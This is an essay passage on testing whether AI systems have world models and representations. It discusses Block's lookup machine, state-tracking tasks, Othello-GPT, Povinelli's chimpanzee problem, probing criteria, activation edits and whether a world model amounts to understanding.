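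Nobody could build Block's machine. With only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, it would have to store 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, whose argument only needs the machine to be conceivable, but it does let evaluators rule out such a machine as the explanation for a real system's behaviour.

Suppose an experimenter hides a ball in one of four boxes and then swaps two boxes at a time. There are six possible swaps, so a table that lists every sequence of 20 swaps from every starting box needs 4 × 6²⁰ rows, or about 15 quadrillion. A system that tracks the ball needs a table of only 24 entries, one for each combination of current box and swap. Using this smaller table still counts as state tracking, because the system must keep a record of the ball's current box to find the right entry. If a system succeeds on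 long, random sequences, an evaluator can rule out the giant table.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes a similar argument from how networks handle new material. After a quarter of the game tree was removed from Othello-GPT's training data, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal, compared with 99.99% before. A stored list of training games would not have contained many of the move sequences in those games. Some of the boards may have been familiar, because different games can lead to the same board, but the network would have had to work out the board to recognise it.

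In Yetman's other example, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. When the researchers reassigned the names so that the relations between colours stayed the same but the individual pairs were unfamiliar, the model scored 36%. Memorised pairs can't explain that score, although the model still missed nearly two thirds of the colours.

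Yetman also considers a less rigid table, a translator that sorts English words by the pairs of letters they contain. It would group an unfamiliar word like "kitty" with "kitten" and translate it as the French "chaton". Yetman argues that such a system already represents features of its input. That is true, but those features are spellings, and representing the spelling of "kitten" is not the same as representing a cat. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text.

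To show that a model tracks the world, an evaluator needs cases where similar inputs have different answers. In the four-box task, replacing one of 20 random swaps with a different one barely changes the input, but the ball ends up in a different box 80% of the time.

### Povinelli's problem

Limited storage and success on new material don't help evaluators choose between two explanations when both are simple. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, raised this problem for the question of whether chimpanzees think about what others see. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee was less likely to approach hidden food if a dominant one had also watched somebody hide it. The low-ranking chimpanzee may have reasoned that the dominant one saw the food and so knew where it was, or it may have followed a rule that dominant chimpanzees go after food if they were facing it when somebody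 hid it.

A chimpanzee that infers what another one sees has to start from something observable, such as which way the other is facing, so a rule about that cue alone will predict the same choice. Researchers tried replacing a dominant chimpanzee that had watched with one that hadn't, but the rule covers that case too. Povinelli and Vonk expected that with such experiments "control will chase control" without end.

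One proposed experiment gives a chimpanzee two buckets to wear, a red one that blocks its view and a blue one that it can see through. The chimpanzee then meets people wearing the buckets for the first time. The reasoning is that if it begged only from the person in the blue bucket, it would have to be using its own experience of seeing, because it had never watched anyone else behave with a bucket on. Andrews argues in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that this experiment is open to the same criticism, and would test whether chimpanzees look for explanations when somebody behaves oddly instead of asking them to predict behaviour.

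The dispute extends to animals' understanding of physical causes. Twenty years after his book on the subject, Povinelli wrote that his early optimism about settling such questions by experiment "requires considerable dampening". Vonk (2020) reported that many comparative psychologists had become more willing to credit some animals with human-like causal reasoning, while others were sceptical.

Povinelli's problem affects tests of AI when an evaluator says which concepts a system used. Povinelli and Henley criticise researchers for confusing functional questions, about what an animal can do, with representational ones, about how its mind does it. Evaluators usually test causal understanding as a functional ability. A system has that ability if it can find causes and predict the effects of interventions in unfamiliar machines with confounders, even if it relies on an abstract rule and has no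 concept of a force.

### A model that fits the choices

Richens and colleagues proved that an evaluator can recover transition probabilities from a capable agent's choices, but the agent need not use those probabilities when it chooses. It is also unclear whose model the evaluator has recovered.

Older theorems, such as one by the statistician Leonard Savage, show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs and goals. Richens and colleagues object that this doesn't show the agent has learned anything, since an evaluator can also fit beliefs and goals to an agent that acts at random. If the evaluator assumes the agent is indifferent to every outcome, any action is consistent with any beliefs. The theorem by Richens and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring the agent to succeed in the real environment.

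The procedure therefore recovers the truth about the environment, but not necessarily what the agent believes. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp half of the time, but an agent believes the figure is 30%. Offered the bets on 25 presses, it would switch from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 7, and the evaluator would estimate the probability as 7/25, or 0.28. The agent would do very badly at some of these bets, so the theorem wouldn't apply. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if the evaluator assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model, which presupposes that the agent has one.

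Behaviour can still provide some evidence that an agent uses a model. Suppose somebody tells a delivery robot that a door is locked. If the robot plans with a map, it should immediately change every route that goes through the door, including ones it has never practised. A robot that has memorised a separate route for each destination is more likely to keep trying the door. An immediate change on all routes suggests that they depend on one record of the door, unless the robot's training already covered that locked door.

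### What counts as a representation

Researchers who look inside a network still have to decide what counts as a representation. In one philosophical tradition, a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that probes are directly relevant on this view because they detect information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the reliance on information a general problem for probing, because the information a probe detects might play no part in what the system does.

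Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations reduce uncertainty about the property. If they narrow the ball's location from four equally likely boxes to two, they carry one bit of information.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
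- **Possible error:** the activations can misrepresent the property, at least in principle.

One of Harding's examples is a language model that fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". It correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", perhaps because it represents "man" as singular. A successful probe would show that the activations carry this information. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher removes the information and changes as little else as possible. If the model was using it, the two verbs should now be about equally likely. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so Harding requires the edit to reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

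The third criterion is that errors in a representation should help explain the model's mistakes. For example, if the activations wrongly marked "man" as plural, the model would choose "wave". Yetman rejects this criterion because errors in a representation don't always correspond to failures in behaviour. A driver who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a map that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for someone who drives only on highways. Yetman instead requires that using the information enables robust behaviour, whether or not that behaviour succeeds.

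The difference matters for V-JEPA 2. Its predictor lost track of a ball in a closed box, although a newly trained probe could still detect the ball. On a purely informational account, the predictor may represent the ball. Harding and Yetman would both want evidence that the information affects what the system does.

### Are activation edits circular?

Richens and colleagues object to using activation edits as evidence of a world model. According to Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that makes good decisions under enough interventions must already have a causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that requiring behaviour to be consistent with an edit therefore amounts to assuming a causal model, so using this requirement to establish a world model risks circular reasoning.

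The circularity objection would hold against a proof that assumed consistent behaviour, but an experiment tests for consistency and can give a negative result, as it did in the version of Othello with standard placement and no flipping. If a positive result logically implied a causal model, it would be strong evidence for one.

The theorem also concerns changes to the environment, but an edit changes only the model's record of it. When researchers flip one disc in Othello-GPT's record, the network can respond correctly if it has learned which moves are legal on each board, even if it hasn't learned which of two simultaneous events caused the other.

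Circularity is a greater danger when one variable causes another. Suppose an evaluator edits a network's record of the lamp from on to off, in the case where the lamp and sensor always switch on together. The network should then predict that the sensor is off if the lamp drives the sensor, but still on if the sensor drives the lamp. The evaluator has to assume one of these wirings to judge which answer is correct. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the edit until the expected answer appears may only have found a way to write that answer into the network. It would be better to settle on an editing method first, then apply it unchanged to networks trained on each wiring, which should give different answers.

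This objection doesn't affect Harding's test for use, which requires only that the model does worse without the information. That low requirement also makes the test weaker. The model might do worse because the edit damaged something else, so the researcher needs to compare the edit with others that disturb the activations equally but leave the information in place.

### A world model without understanding

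Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a system that passes all of these tests and models both states and transitions may still fall short of human understanding. They base this argument on three cases from philosophy. They decline to define understanding, and they don't claim that AI systems are incapable of it.

The first is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, somebody lines up 641 dominoes and knocks over the first. Chains of dominoes then test one possible divisor after another. If any of them divides 641, a row called the "divisor stretch" falls. The row stays standing. With a model that tracks every domino, we can explain this only by the fact that no neighbouring domino fell, but a much better explanation is that 641 is prime.

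The second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know whether each step of a proof is correct and why the steps come in a particular order. Gupta and Pruthi's example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime with a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (for example, 13 = 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can easily check this proof but struggle to understand it.

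The third comes from Karl Popper. A student may be able to picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Niels Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Popper would say that this student doesn't understand Bohr's theory as the solution to a problem.

The domino case doesn't count against either world-model competence or causal understanding as evaluators test them. A perfect simulator of the dominoes could also predict what would happen if somebody added one more. It would run the chains and find that the divisor stretch falls, because 642 is even. But it lacks a general idea that applies to other machines. Given a computer that tests for primes with water and pipes, a system that knew about prime numbers could predict the result without tracing the water. This part of understanding affects behaviour, so an evaluator can test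 it.

One reply is that "641 is prime" could itself be a state in the world model. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can be a state, no failure could count against the theory that understanding consists in having a world model, and the theory becomes circular. This is a fair criticism of the general theory, but a claim about a particular model can still be tested. An evaluator could name the state in advance, look for it with a probe, change it from "prime" to "not prime", and check whether the model now predicts that the divisor stretch will fall.

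### Disputes about evidence and disputes about words

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly what a system would do and how it worked. Block specified his machine completely. He and Ben-Yami agree that it isn't intelligent but disagree about whether that is because of its behaviour or its processing, and no experiment could settle the question. Philosophers could know everything about V-JEPA 2's activations and still disagree about whether information alone is enough for representation. The dispute over the student who has never heard of Bohr's problem is mostly about what "understand" means.

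Whether a network tracks a ball or matches similar sequences is a question of fact, and so is whether its later layers use the information a probe can read. Povinelli's question about chimpanzees is also factual, but behaviour may never answer it, and researchers can't edit a chimpanzee's thoughts as they can edit a network's activations. Saying that a model "understands" the boxes invites both kinds of dispute. Evaluators can more easily check the claims that the model found the ball after 20 unfamiliar swaps and that editing its record of the ball changed its answer.
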